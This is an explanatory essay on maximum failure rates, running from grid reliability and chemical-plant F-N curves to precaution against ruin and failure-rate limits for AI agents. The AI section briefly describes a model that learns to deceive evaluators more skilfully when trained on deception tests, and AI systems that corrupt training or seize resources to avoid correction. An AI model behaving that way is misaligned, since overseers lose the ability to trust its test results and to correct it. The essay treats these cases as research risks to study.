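A grid operator cannot check a limit of one event in 100 years against its own records, so the result depends on the simulation. As a safeguard, the commission requires ERCOT to publish its assumptions for comment before the commission approves them. ERCOT's (2026) summary of the comments on the first assessment lists disagreements about several assumptions that could decide whether the grid passes.

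Whether a grid meets the duration limit depends partly on how much weight the model gives each past year's weather. Suppose the model weights 45 historical years equally, and only the weather of 2021 can cause a shortage of 12 hours or more. Then 2021 accounts for 2.2 per cent of the simulations, and the grid meets the limit if no more than 45 per cent of the 2021 simulations include such a shortage. If 2021 counted twice as much as any other year, that maximum would fall to about 23 per cent. ERCOT proposed giving more weight to recent years. Nine of the eleven commenters who responded opposed its method and asked for a proper meteorological analysis or for new weights on the extreme years only.

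There was also disagreement about how well power stations now withstand cold. Earlier studies assumed that the state's new weather protection rule prevents 85 per cent of weather-related breakdowns. ERCOT wanted to assume a lower percentage in extreme temperatures, which seems prudent for a standard aimed at extreme events. Seven of twelve commenters disagreed, and several argued that the plants' performance in a more recent winter storm did not support the change. A few suggested raising the figure, to as much as 95 per cent, which would cut the assumed remaining breakdowns by a factor of three, from 15 per cent to 5 per cent.

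The commenters mostly accepted ERCOT's proposed size limit of 13,988 MW for 2026, which is almost exactly the average cut during the 2021 storm and well below the peak cut. For 2029, ERCOT proposed 14,509 MW, which it calculated by scaling up the 2026 limit with forecast demand. Commenters were less comfortable with this scaling, which assumes that the load that utilities can cut in rotating outages grows as fast as total demand. That may not be true if much of the growth comes from a few very large users.

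### The first assessment

ERCOT began its first assessment under the standard in 2026, covering that year's grid and the one expected in 2029. The rule requires a new assessment at least every three years.

The biggest difficulty has been forecasting demand from data centres. Fourteen commenters wanted ERCOT to use a revised forecast even if that delayed the assessment. In its monthly report for June, ERCOT (2026) said the revised forecast would not be available until mid-August, which would delay the assessment. Texas then paused new data centre connections during an audit that the governor had ordered. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, reports that officials thought the pause might affect both the long-term forecast and the assessment.

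Planners elsewhere face the same uncertainty. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's main power systems, compares simulated shortages in each region with set thresholds. It found a risk of inadequate supply over the next decade in 13 of 23 areas, and the forecast growth in summer demand was 69 per cent higher than a year earlier (Henry, *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*). The corporation uses these thresholds to classify risks, whereas the Texas criteria are a standard that a regulator has adopted for a particular grid.

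## Accidents with very many deaths or no recovery

The aviation limit for catastrophic failures is the same for two deaths as for four hundred, and the Texas limit on long power cuts is the same for 13 hours as for 71. Some regulators of chemical plants have instead used limits that keep falling as the number of deaths rises, though they disagree about how steeply the limits should fall. Some authors reject the idea of a permitted frequency for accidents that nobody could recover from.

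### Frequency and number of deaths

An F-N curve describes how often a site has accidents of different sizes. F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. Suppose that a chemical plant has three possible accidents:

- a fire that kills 2 people, with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year;
- an explosion that kills 20, with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year;
- a toxic cloud that kills 100, with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year.

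F(100) is then 10⁻⁶. F(20) is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the toxic cloud also kills at least 20 people, and F(2) is 2.11 × 10⁻⁴.

A regulator can limit the whole curve with a criterion of the form

F(N) ≤ C ÷ Nᵃ for every N

where C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and a determines how fast the limit falls. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with slope −a. If a is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths have to be ten times rarer. If a is 2, they have to be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, describes the first kind of line as risk neutral and the second as risk averse.

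### The Dutch and British figures

The Dutch line for hazardous sites had a C of 10⁻³ a year and an a of 2, so accidents with ten or more deaths were allowed at most once in 100,000 years at each site. Officials developed the line for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major-hazard sites, according to Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*.

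In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates these sites. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes a single point instead of a line. An accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk that remained after some improvements to be just tolerable. Like the aviation limit, it therefore started from a risk that society already accepted. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid for very different accidents, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

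The table extends the British figure to other numbers of deaths with an a of 1, which is an assumption made here for comparison.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch line (a = 2) | British figure, extended with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| 10 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 50 or more | Once in 2.5 million years | Once in 5,000 years |
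| 1,000 or more | Once in a billion years | Once in 100,000 years |

At 50 deaths the Dutch line is 500 times as strict as the British figure. The imaginary plant's frequency of accidents with 50 or more deaths is 10⁻⁶ a year, which is well within the British figure. But the plant fails the Dutch test by a factor of about four at 20 deaths and ten at 100. *Societal risk criteria*, an article by the consultancy Risktec, finds that regulators' lines differ by a factor of more than 100, although the Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) described the Dutch values as a European consensus.

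The two figures also had different consequences. The British one is an upper limit, and a company below it must still reduce its risks as far as is reasonably practicable. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites, states a policy of not enforcing reductions where the only concern is the number of people who could die together. The VROM-Inspectie, a Dutch government inspectorate, pointed out that the Dutch line was an "orientation value" without legal force. Local authorities could approve a site above or below the line, but in both cases they had to give reasons for accepting the risk.

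Officials found the line hard to use. According to the Ministerie van VROM, then the Dutch environment ministry, two advisory councils complained that many people could not understand a limit drawn as a graph. The councils also thought it unfair to apply the same line to a filling station and to a chemical complex with many installations. On 1 January 2024, the Netherlands replaced the line with "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where planners have to consider the effects of a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud (Post, 2023, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*).

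With either line, it is still hard to show that a site complies. Jonkman and colleagues note that calculated risks for rare industrial accidents can vary by orders of magnitude with the model and the analyst's judgement. The Dutch government therefore prescribed one model for everybody, which makes the results consistent but no more accurate.

### Expected deaths under the two lines

The F-N curve also gives the expected number of deaths a year:

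expected deaths = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

An accident that kills 20 people adds its frequency to F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(20), so its frequency is included in the sum 20 times, once for each death. For the imaginary plant, the sum is 7 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year. Multiplying each accident's frequency by its number of deaths and adding the products gives the same result.

If a site is exactly at its limit for every N, up to a largest possible accident with M deaths, its expected number of deaths depends on a. When a is 1, the expected number is C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M), or roughly C × (ln M + 0.58), which keeps growing as M grows. When a is 2, the expected number is C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/M²), which never exceeds 1.645 × C.

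| Largest possible accident | Expected deaths a year, a = 1 and C = 10⁻² | Expected deaths a year, a = 2 and C = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 0.052 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.098 | 0.0016 |
| 1 million deaths | 0.144 | 0.0016 |
| 8 billion deaths | 0.234 | 0.0016 |

A line with an a of 1 therefore limits expected deaths only if something else limits the size of the largest accident. For a chemical plant, the number of people who live nearby sets that limit. Expected deaths grow slowly as the largest possible accident gets bigger, rising by a factor of 4.5 when its size goes from 100 deaths to everyone on Earth.

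The value of a also determines which accidents cause most of the expected deaths. If a is 1 and the largest accident kills 10,000 people, accidents that kill at least 100 people cause 57 per cent of the expected deaths. If a is 2, they cause about 1 per cent.

### Where the square comes from

The Delft textbook derives an a of 2 from a limit on a whole country's deaths from one kind of activity. The limit uses both the average number of deaths a year and the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly number strays from that average:

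average + k × standard deviation ≤ 100 × β

Here k is the weight given to unpredictability, with a proposed value of 3. The factor β is 100 for voluntary activities such as mountain climbing and 0.01 for factories that impose a risk on neighbours who gain nothing from them.

Suppose that there are S independent sites, and that each has an accident with N deaths with a probability of p a year. The standard deviation of the yearly deaths is then about N × √(pS). The average is much smaller when accidents are rare, so leave it out and solve for p:

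p ≤ (100β ÷ (k√S))² ÷ N²

The probability appears under a square root, so N appears squared in the limit. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C equals the Dutch value of 10⁻³.

The agreement depends on the choice of β and on the formula's assumption that the sites fail independently. When the textbook derives the limit for an individual neighbour, it uses a β of 0.01 for factories, which would make the line nine times as strict. If one cause could make all 1,000 sites fail at once, the same national limit would require a C of 10⁻⁶.

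### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

Supporters of a steep line argue that deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jonkman and colleagues observe that many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed, while one with many deaths can shock a nation. They also cite psychological studies in which people judge a risk as greater if it could cause a catastrophe. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a decision about whether a safety measure costs too much should likewise reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". There are also practical reasons, since a hospital can treat ten burn victims better than a thousand, and a town that loses half its people loses its schools and businesses as well.

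The statistics give weaker support. Rasbash found that fires with many deaths were especially rare in records of fatal fires, and took this as evidence of an aversion to catastrophe. But they might be rare because few buildings hold hundreds of people.

The main argument against giving extra weight to accidents with many deaths is that it can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a factory can either store a toxic gas on site, with a 10⁻⁶ chance a year of an accident that kills 100 people, or have the gas delivered daily by lorry, with a 9 × 10⁻⁴ chance a year of a crash that kills one person. The storage tank fails the Dutch test by a factor of ten and the lorries pass, although the lorries can be expected to kill nine times as many people.

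Taken literally, a line with an a of 2 implies that an accident with 1,000 deaths is as bad as a million accidents with one death each, because the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the square of the harm. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio. Public fear does not justify it either. The UK government's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* notes that people fear death from some causes much more than from others, but fear of cancer, for example, has nothing to do with how many people die at once. It seems better to estimate the additional damage from a large accident directly than to hide it in an exponent.

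The exponent a matters little in some decisions. When Jonkman and colleagues ranked Dutch dike areas by the risk of many deaths, the top eight areas were the same whether a was 1 or 2.

### Two sites that pass separately

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to F-N lines of any slope because a site passes or fails solely on the point on its curve where F(N) is highest relative to the limit.

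Suppose an F-N criterion limits the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people to 1/N a year. One site has a single type of accident, which kills ten people once in ten years. It is exactly at the limit, with one expected death a year. A second site is at 90 per cent of the limit for every N up to 1,000, with 6.7 expected deaths a year. The second site is safer by the F-N criterion, although its expected deaths are nearly seven times as high.

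Their other objection is that the criterion contradicts itself when someone combines two sites. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates it with an example. One site has an accident with 10 deaths every ten years, and the other has one with 100 deaths every hundred years. Each site has a limit of 1/N, and together they should be allowed the sum, 2/N.

| | Accidents a year with 10 or more deaths | Limit | Accidents a year with 100 or more deaths | Limit |
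|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second site | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Each site is exactly at its limit, but together they reach at most 55 per cent of their combined limit. If accidents became 50 per cent more frequent at both sites, each would exceed its own limit while the pair stayed within the combined one. A company could then make two intolerable sites count as tolerable by classifying them as a single site.

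Evans and Verlander would instead assign each possible accident a disutility, or amount of harm, and judge a site by its expected disutility. If the disutility is the number of deaths, each site scores 1 and the pair scores 2, the sum of the two limits. This method can also include extra aversion to accidents with many deaths, since the disutility of 100 deaths can be set at more than ten times that of 10 deaths.

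HSE concedes that F-N curves have drawbacks but considers them helpful "in the absence of much else", provided people treat the criteria as guidelines. It also points out that nobody agrees on the weights a sum would need, for instance for a child's death compared with an old person's. That problem is real, but choosing a and C also involves a less visible judgement about weights.

A better defence of the line is that a sum lets companies trade one kind of accident for another. A plant could double the frequency of its worst accident and compensate by preventing falls from ladders. Preventing this trade requires a separate limit on large accidents. Evans and Verlander's examples show that an F-N line should not be used to rank options or judge combined sites, but a regulator can still use one to identify sites that need a closer look.

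### When the average depends on the worst case

A regulator can minimise average harm only if the average is a definite number. Suppose a regulator limits accidents of some type to one in 1,000 years, and the probability that an accident kills N or more people is 1/√N. Half of these accidents kill three people or fewer. If the worst possible accident kills 10,000, the average is about 200 deaths per accident, or 0.2 a year. If the worst kills a million, the average is about 2,000, or 2 a year. If there is no worst case, the average is infinite, even though the accident frequency is the same in all three cases.

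This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an event falls so slowly with its size that the largest events dominate the total. If the worst accident kills a million people, it accounts for half of the expected deaths but happens only once in a million years. Records of a few dozen accidents would almost certainly contain nothing like it, so their average would be far too low.

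Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance about a distribution can fatten the predicted tail even when the true tail is thin. Take a quantity with a normal distribution, such as the yearly peak load on a structure. The chance of a value more than six standard deviations above the average is about 10⁻⁹. Suppose the engineer knows the average but has to estimate the standard deviation from ten measurements, with no other information about it. Because the true standard deviation may be larger than the estimate, the chance of a value more than six estimated standard deviations above the average is 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 67,000 times as high. More measurements make the predicted tail thinner, but never quite as thin as that of the normal distribution.

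Weitzman combined this effect with the common economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. If a catastrophe could reduce consumption towards zero, the value of an extra dollar in the worst cases grows faster than the probability of those cases falls. Under his "dismal theorem", the amount society should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption has no upper limit.

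A simplified example shows how such a result arises. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves people with a fraction x of their present income, with every fraction between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose also that an extra dollar is then worth 1/x² times as much as it is now. The average of 1/x² is infinite, so a dollar set aside for the catastrophe is worth infinitely many of today's dollars. If income cannot fall below 1 per cent of its present level, that dollar is worth about two of today's dollars. If the minimum is 0.01 per cent, it is worth about 200.

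Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on society's aversion to risk. The example supports his objection, because any floor under income makes the answer finite. But it also supports a weaker version of Weitzman's claim, because moving the floor from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent changed the value a hundredfold, and no one has data on which floor is right. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematics. The basic idea that expected harm may depend almost entirely on a worst case nobody can specify is enough to matter for a maximum failure rate.

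### Accidents that end the process

Some events have no successor. A company can go bankrupt only once, and a species can die out only once. If such an event has a probability of 10⁻⁴ a year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − 10⁻⁴)ᵗ:

| Years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

An ordinary accident at the same rate would also happen about once in 10,000 years, but people could repair the damage and continue. An irrecoverable event also takes away every later year, so the harm depends on how long the process would otherwise have lasted. Risks from different sources add up, so ten independent sources, each at 10⁻⁴ a year, would reduce the chance of surviving 10,000 years from 37 per cent with one source to 0.005 per cent.

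At any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero. That chance is positive only if every yearly risk is below one and the risks add up to a finite total. If the risk is 10⁻⁴ a year for the first century and halves every century after that, the risks add up to 0.02, and the chance of surviving forever is 98 per cent.

For the long-run chance of survival to stay above zero, the annual risk must fall fast enough that its sum over all years is finite. If the risk in year t is 1/(10,000 + t), it starts at about 10⁻⁴ and falls every year, but the sum is infinite. The chance of survival is 50 per cent after 10,000 years and 1 per cent after 990,000 years, and it tends to zero. A specification for an irrecoverable event therefore needs either an end date or a schedule that lowers the permitted rate fast enough.

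### The argument for a separate rule

Taleb, Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that no frequency of such events should be permitted. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, but apply a stricter rule to ruin, which they define as total and irreversible harm to a system, such as the extinction of humanity. Under this rule, nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of ruin without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and the action's proponents must supply the evidence.

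Taleb and colleagues argue that small risks of ruin accumulate. A one in 10,000 risk may look reasonable as a single exception, but the same reasoning would justify the next exception too, and after 10,000 of them the chance of ruin is 63 per cent. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

The calculation is correct for an endless series of equal risks, but the conclusion goes too far. A one in 10,000 risk that people take once is still one in 10,000. Society could also set a total for all such risks, say one in 1,000, and refuse any more once it reached that total. This would be hard to enforce, since each generation would be tempted to raise the total, but it would limit the accumulated risk without forbidding every risk.

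The next premise is that harm should include how long the destruction lasts. On this premise, ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every finite benefit. Treating the harm as infinite is the weakest step in the argument, because a ruin probability of one in ten would then be no worse than one in a trillion, since the expected harm would be infinite in both cases. Refusing to act would not help, because doing nothing also leaves some chance of ruin.

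Taleb and colleagues don't consistently apply the premise that ruin is infinitely harmful. They call a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ "not quite worrisome", and they treat natural variations as practically free of risk because life has survived trillions of them. Both judgements depend on the size of a probability, so they fit better with a harm that is very large but finite. A harm of that size would still justify very strict limits.

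Their premise about evidence is more convincing. People can learn from the first accidents when the harm is local, but evidence of ruin arrives too late to help. A good record proves little in a tightly connected system, because shocks that used to stay in one place can now spread. Their example is the financial system, which looked stable from the 1980s until the crash of 2008. They argue that an analyst can often tell from a system's connections whether harm could spread through all of it, without estimating any probability. This is useful for the same reason as counting a fleet with shared software as one unit of exposure. However, it shows only that a failure could reach the whole system, and such a failure may still be mild.

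That gap matters in their two applications. They accept cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power as long as there is little enough of it to keep accidents local. They apply the strict rule to genetically modified crops because these can crossbreed with wild plants and farmers grow the same varieties over huge areas. In their view, selective breeding is different because it changes plants slowly and harmful variants die out locally. These are reasons to expect that a mistake with modified crops could spread widely and be hard to reverse. But the paper does not describe how such crops could end human life or the food supply everywhere, so its case that they threaten ruin is incomplete.

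### Whether the rule forbids too much

Taleb and colleagues respond well to the common objection that, because nothing is completely safe, a person who followed precautionary rules consistently could not even cross the road. They point out that one pedestrian's death does not cause others, and that a population survives such accidents. Their rule lets people take local risks and learn from local failures. It is much more restrictive for anything with global reach, because it requires near-certainty of safety. That is an exceptionally high standard, since even 10⁻⁹ is difficult to demonstrate.

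Another objection is that abstaining also harms people. Supporters of modified crops say that they could reduce hunger, and that "golden rice", which contains a precursor of vitamin A, could prevent a common deficiency. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to recommending Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. They blame hunger on bad policies, such as converting more than 40 per cent of the American maize crop into ethanol, and point to ordinary vitamin supplements as an alternative to golden rice. If those alternatives work, abstaining does little harm. But whether they work has to be checked in each case, and a government that could change its ethanol policy might not do so.

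The objection is most serious when abstaining increases the risk of ruin. Suppose humanity faces a natural extinction risk of 10⁻⁴ a year, and a new technology would halve that risk but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction when it is introduced. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37 per cent without the technology and 61 per cent with it, and the lower natural risk offsets the initial risk after about 20 years. A rule that rejects every action with a genuine risk of ruin would still rule out the technology.

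Taleb and colleagues would doubt the numbers. They warn that new interventions tend to have unforeseen effects, and they prefer to remove the activity that creates a threat or to put barriers in the system so that shocks cannot spread. Their doubt is partly justified, because the estimate of one in 1,000 could easily be too low. But asteroid impacts are not caused by an activity that people could give up, and for such threats people have to compare probabilities.

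HSE's rule is less absolute. It believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood", but for most hazards it asks for stricter measures as the uncertainty grows and the possible harm becomes harder to reverse. It considers a ban when the benefits cannot justify the risk. It also examines the dangers that a precaution creates. For example, a ban on one solvent may lead factories to use a more hazardous one.

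## Maximum failure rates for AI systems

A popular AI model may answer a billion requests a day, in applications its developer has never seen. Several people have proposed maximum failure rates for such systems. The proposals count different things as failures and divide by different units, so their numbers are hard to compare.

### Requests, tasks, agent-hours and model-years

A model that fails on one request in ten million (10⁻⁷) will fail 100 times a day if it receives a billion requests a day. That rate is trivial if the failures are poor film recommendations, but intolerable if each one could help somebody make a nerve agent.

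The same failures give very different rates in different units. Suppose that all the requests come from agents, which make 100 requests per task and take two hours over each task:

| Unit of exposure | Quantity per day | Failures per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 billion | 10⁻⁷ |
| Task | 10 million | 10⁻⁵ |
| Agent-hour | 20 million | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Model-year | 1/365 | 36,500 |

A rate per request suits a chatbot whose answers stand alone, and a rate per task suits a customer who wants a finished piece of work. A rate per agent-hour lets us compare an agent with machinery. For example, 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour would fall in SIL 1, the least strict band of IEC 61508. A rate per model-year suits failures that affect every copy of a model at once.

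A failure rate borrowed from another industry can mean something different if its unit changes. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per decision, fails about every 11.6 days. That is correct, but the aviation limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and Yao's system fails 3.6 million times as often as that limit allows. It would need an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per decision to meet the limit. However, Yao treats every error as a catastrophe. If only one error in a million led to a catastrophe, catastrophes would occur about every 32,000 years.

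### Low and high stakes

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes in *low stakes alignment* that good average performance is enough when stakes are low, meaning that no single action matters much. Developers can then train the model on the decisions that come up in practice, without anticipating the rare and difficult ones. If the model starts to behave badly, they collect more data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano adds that AI systems must not be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people, since either would prevent developers from correcting them.

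The harm done before a correction is roughly

failures per day × days until correction × harm per failure

If a model fails 100 times a day and takes a week to retrain, it will fail 700 times in the meantime. At $10 per failure, that costs $7,000, and the developer can reduce the total by retraining faster. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, retraining afterwards would be too late to save them, so the developer has to know before release how often such failures will happen.

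Quick correction also requires somebody to notice the failures. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the engineers' distinction between evident and hidden failures to AI. Developers can test whether a model deceives them by giving it an apparent opportunity to do so. If they then train the model to pass such tests, they may teach it either to be honest or to deceive them more skilfully. In the second case, the recorded failure rate falls but the true rate does not.

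Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, also warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. They ask how to compare widespread distress from chatbot conversations with the injuries and pollution from an AI-controlled chemical plant. A failure rate per request isn't enough to make that comparison. Christiano's condition also needs some care here, because one slightly wrong answer may be a low-stakes failure, but the same answer given to 100 million people within a week may not be.

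### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer might test a model on a few thousand requests before it receives billions. If 1,000 test requests produce no failures, the 3/T upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, which would allow three million failures a day at a billion requests a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from each test request by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer, which the paper calls the request's elicitation probability. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. The elicitation probability can be estimated even when it is far too small for the harmful answer to appear in a test, because the model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of words.

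The method then looks at the largest of these probabilities. As the number of requests grows, the largest one tends to rise along a regular curve, which the researchers fit with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use for floods. Suppose that the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in requests:

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
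| 10 | 10⁻²⁴ |
| 100 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 million | 18% |

The first three rows come from the test, and the other three are the forecast. A tester who only counted harmful answers to the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found none. The forecast is that a million requests will probably include one that produces the harmful answer about one time in six.

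In experiments, such forecasts predicted several kinds of unwanted behaviour across up to a thousand times as many requests as were used to make them. This improves on counting failures, but it doesn't reach the number of requests a popular model receives. Extrapolating a test of 100,000 requests a thousandfold covers 100 million requests. A model that receives a billion requests a day would reach that number in about two and a half hours.

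The forecast also assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests drawing test requests from past use or a small trial release, then tracking the highest elicitation probability while the model is in service. Ordinary users may well keep making similar requests, but an attacker searches for one that works. Testers can imitate the attacker by optimising requests to trigger the behaviour. This may find a failure that random requests would miss, but it doesn't measure how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

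### Task length and the chance of failure

For an agent that works for hours, the length of the task matters as well as the number of tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of such results, which is that an agent may have the same chance of making a mistake that causes it to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of success on a task of length t would then be exp(−λt), the same formula as for a pump controller or any other unit with a constant failure rate λ. The 50 per cent horizon is the half-life, and the other horizons can be calculated from it. The 80 per cent horizon is 0.32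 times as long, the 99 per cent horizon is 1/69 as long, and the 99.9 per cent horizon is 1/693 as long.

If the model holds, it also predicts when agents will become reliable at a given task. At the time, horizons were doubling every seven months. Going from 50 to 99.9 per cent success on tasks of the same length takes 9.4 doublings, or five and a half years at that pace. With a doubling time of four months it would take about three years.

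Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive", and later results did not fit a constant failure rate well. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would give an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

One possible reason is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, for example because an agent that has worked for an hour without failing has understood the problem correctly. Analysts have described this with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and a κ below one means a falling failure rate. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), one analysis found a κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord himself concluded in 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. The two horizons of Claude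 Opus 4.5 imply a κ of about 0.48.

But the same pattern can arise when the failure rate never changes during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and of a week on the other half. Its 50 per cent horizon is then 76 minutes, and its 80 per cent horizon is 7.4 minutes, again less than a tenth as long. Only runs on the easier tasks survive to longer durations, so the average failure rate appears to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that horizon curves cannot separate the two explanations, because each point on them comes from different tasks. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between them.

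If the failure rate really falls during a run, operators have reason to trust an agent more after it has worked well for an hour. If the rate only appears to fall because some tasks are harder than others, operators can limit failures by finding out which tasks are hard and should avoid giving them to the agent.

A 50 per cent horizon is a poor basis for a strict limit. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and calculates the horizons for higher success rates in two ways.

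| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The two columns differ by a factor of two at 80 per cent and by a factor of about 80 at 99.9 per cent. It is not yet settled which curve to use. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data and finds that a different statistical model predicts success better overall than the baseline method. Even the 50 per cent figure is uncertain for the newest agents, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

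Failing a task is also different from causing harm. An agent that gives up on a programming problem fails without hurting anyone, and an agent may pass the test even if it deletes a customer's files on the way to the right answer. A longer horizon can increase the possible harm, because people leave a capable agent alone for longer. Horizons also count minutes of human work, so if an agent does an hour's work in six minutes, its failure rate per hour of running time is ten times its rate per hour of human work.

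### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so they share every weakness. Unlike the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike failure, the copies generate words partly at random. Two copies may therefore respond differently to the same request, but their failures still aren't independent.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is difficult and that the model fails on it half the time, while it never fails on the others. A single copy fails on 5 × 10⁻⁵ of requests. If the failures of two copies were independent, both would fail on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ of requests. In fact, when both receive the same difficult request they both fail a quarter of the time, so they fail together on 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of requests, 10,000 times as often. In general,

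P(both fail) = average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

where p is the elicitation probability of each request. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every request is equally difficult.

Majority voting among copies of an AI system may not lower the failure rate at all. In the example, at least two of three copies fail on half of the difficult requests, so voting fails as often as a single copy. Having a second copy check the first one's work has the same problem, although checking an answer may be easier than producing it.

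Agents can also influence one another, because one agent's output becomes another's input. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in a single incident.

When a failure would affect a whole model, each model counts as one observation, even if it has answered billions of requests. If a developer has released ten models without a certain type of failure, the upper limit on the share of such models that have it is 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Applying this limit to the next model assumes that it resembles the previous ten, but developers usually intend it to be more capable.

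### A certificate for a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose separating the choice of a limit from the test of whether a system meets it. A public authority first sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations over which it applies, such as glare on a camera or different wordings of a question. A statistical method then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

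For a network that recognises pedestrians, the method works in four steps:

1. Draw random images of pedestrians and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Alter each image many times within the permitted range, and record the network's confidence in its best wrong answer.
3. Fit a normal distribution to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and calculate how often the confidence would cross the threshold for an error.
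4. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The test needs no access to the inside of the network, so an outside body could repeat it. Levy and Perl report that the results were within 1 per cent of the true probability on networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. For language models with random typing errors in the input, the estimate was 94.44 per cent correct behaviour, and the true figure was 94.61 per cent.

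An error of 0.17 percentage points is acceptable for a limit of one failure in ten, but the example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the error is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. At a limit this low, the calculation depends on the shape of the normal distribution about six standard deviations from its centre, where a sample of ordinary size has no data.

The margin in the fourth step is an even greater obstacle. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality and say that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, the calculation is

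n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images a second, the test based on Hoeffding's inequality would take 73,000 years. Running the system on 4.6 billion images without a failure would support the same claim, because Hoeffding's inequality requires far more images than necessary when failures are rare.

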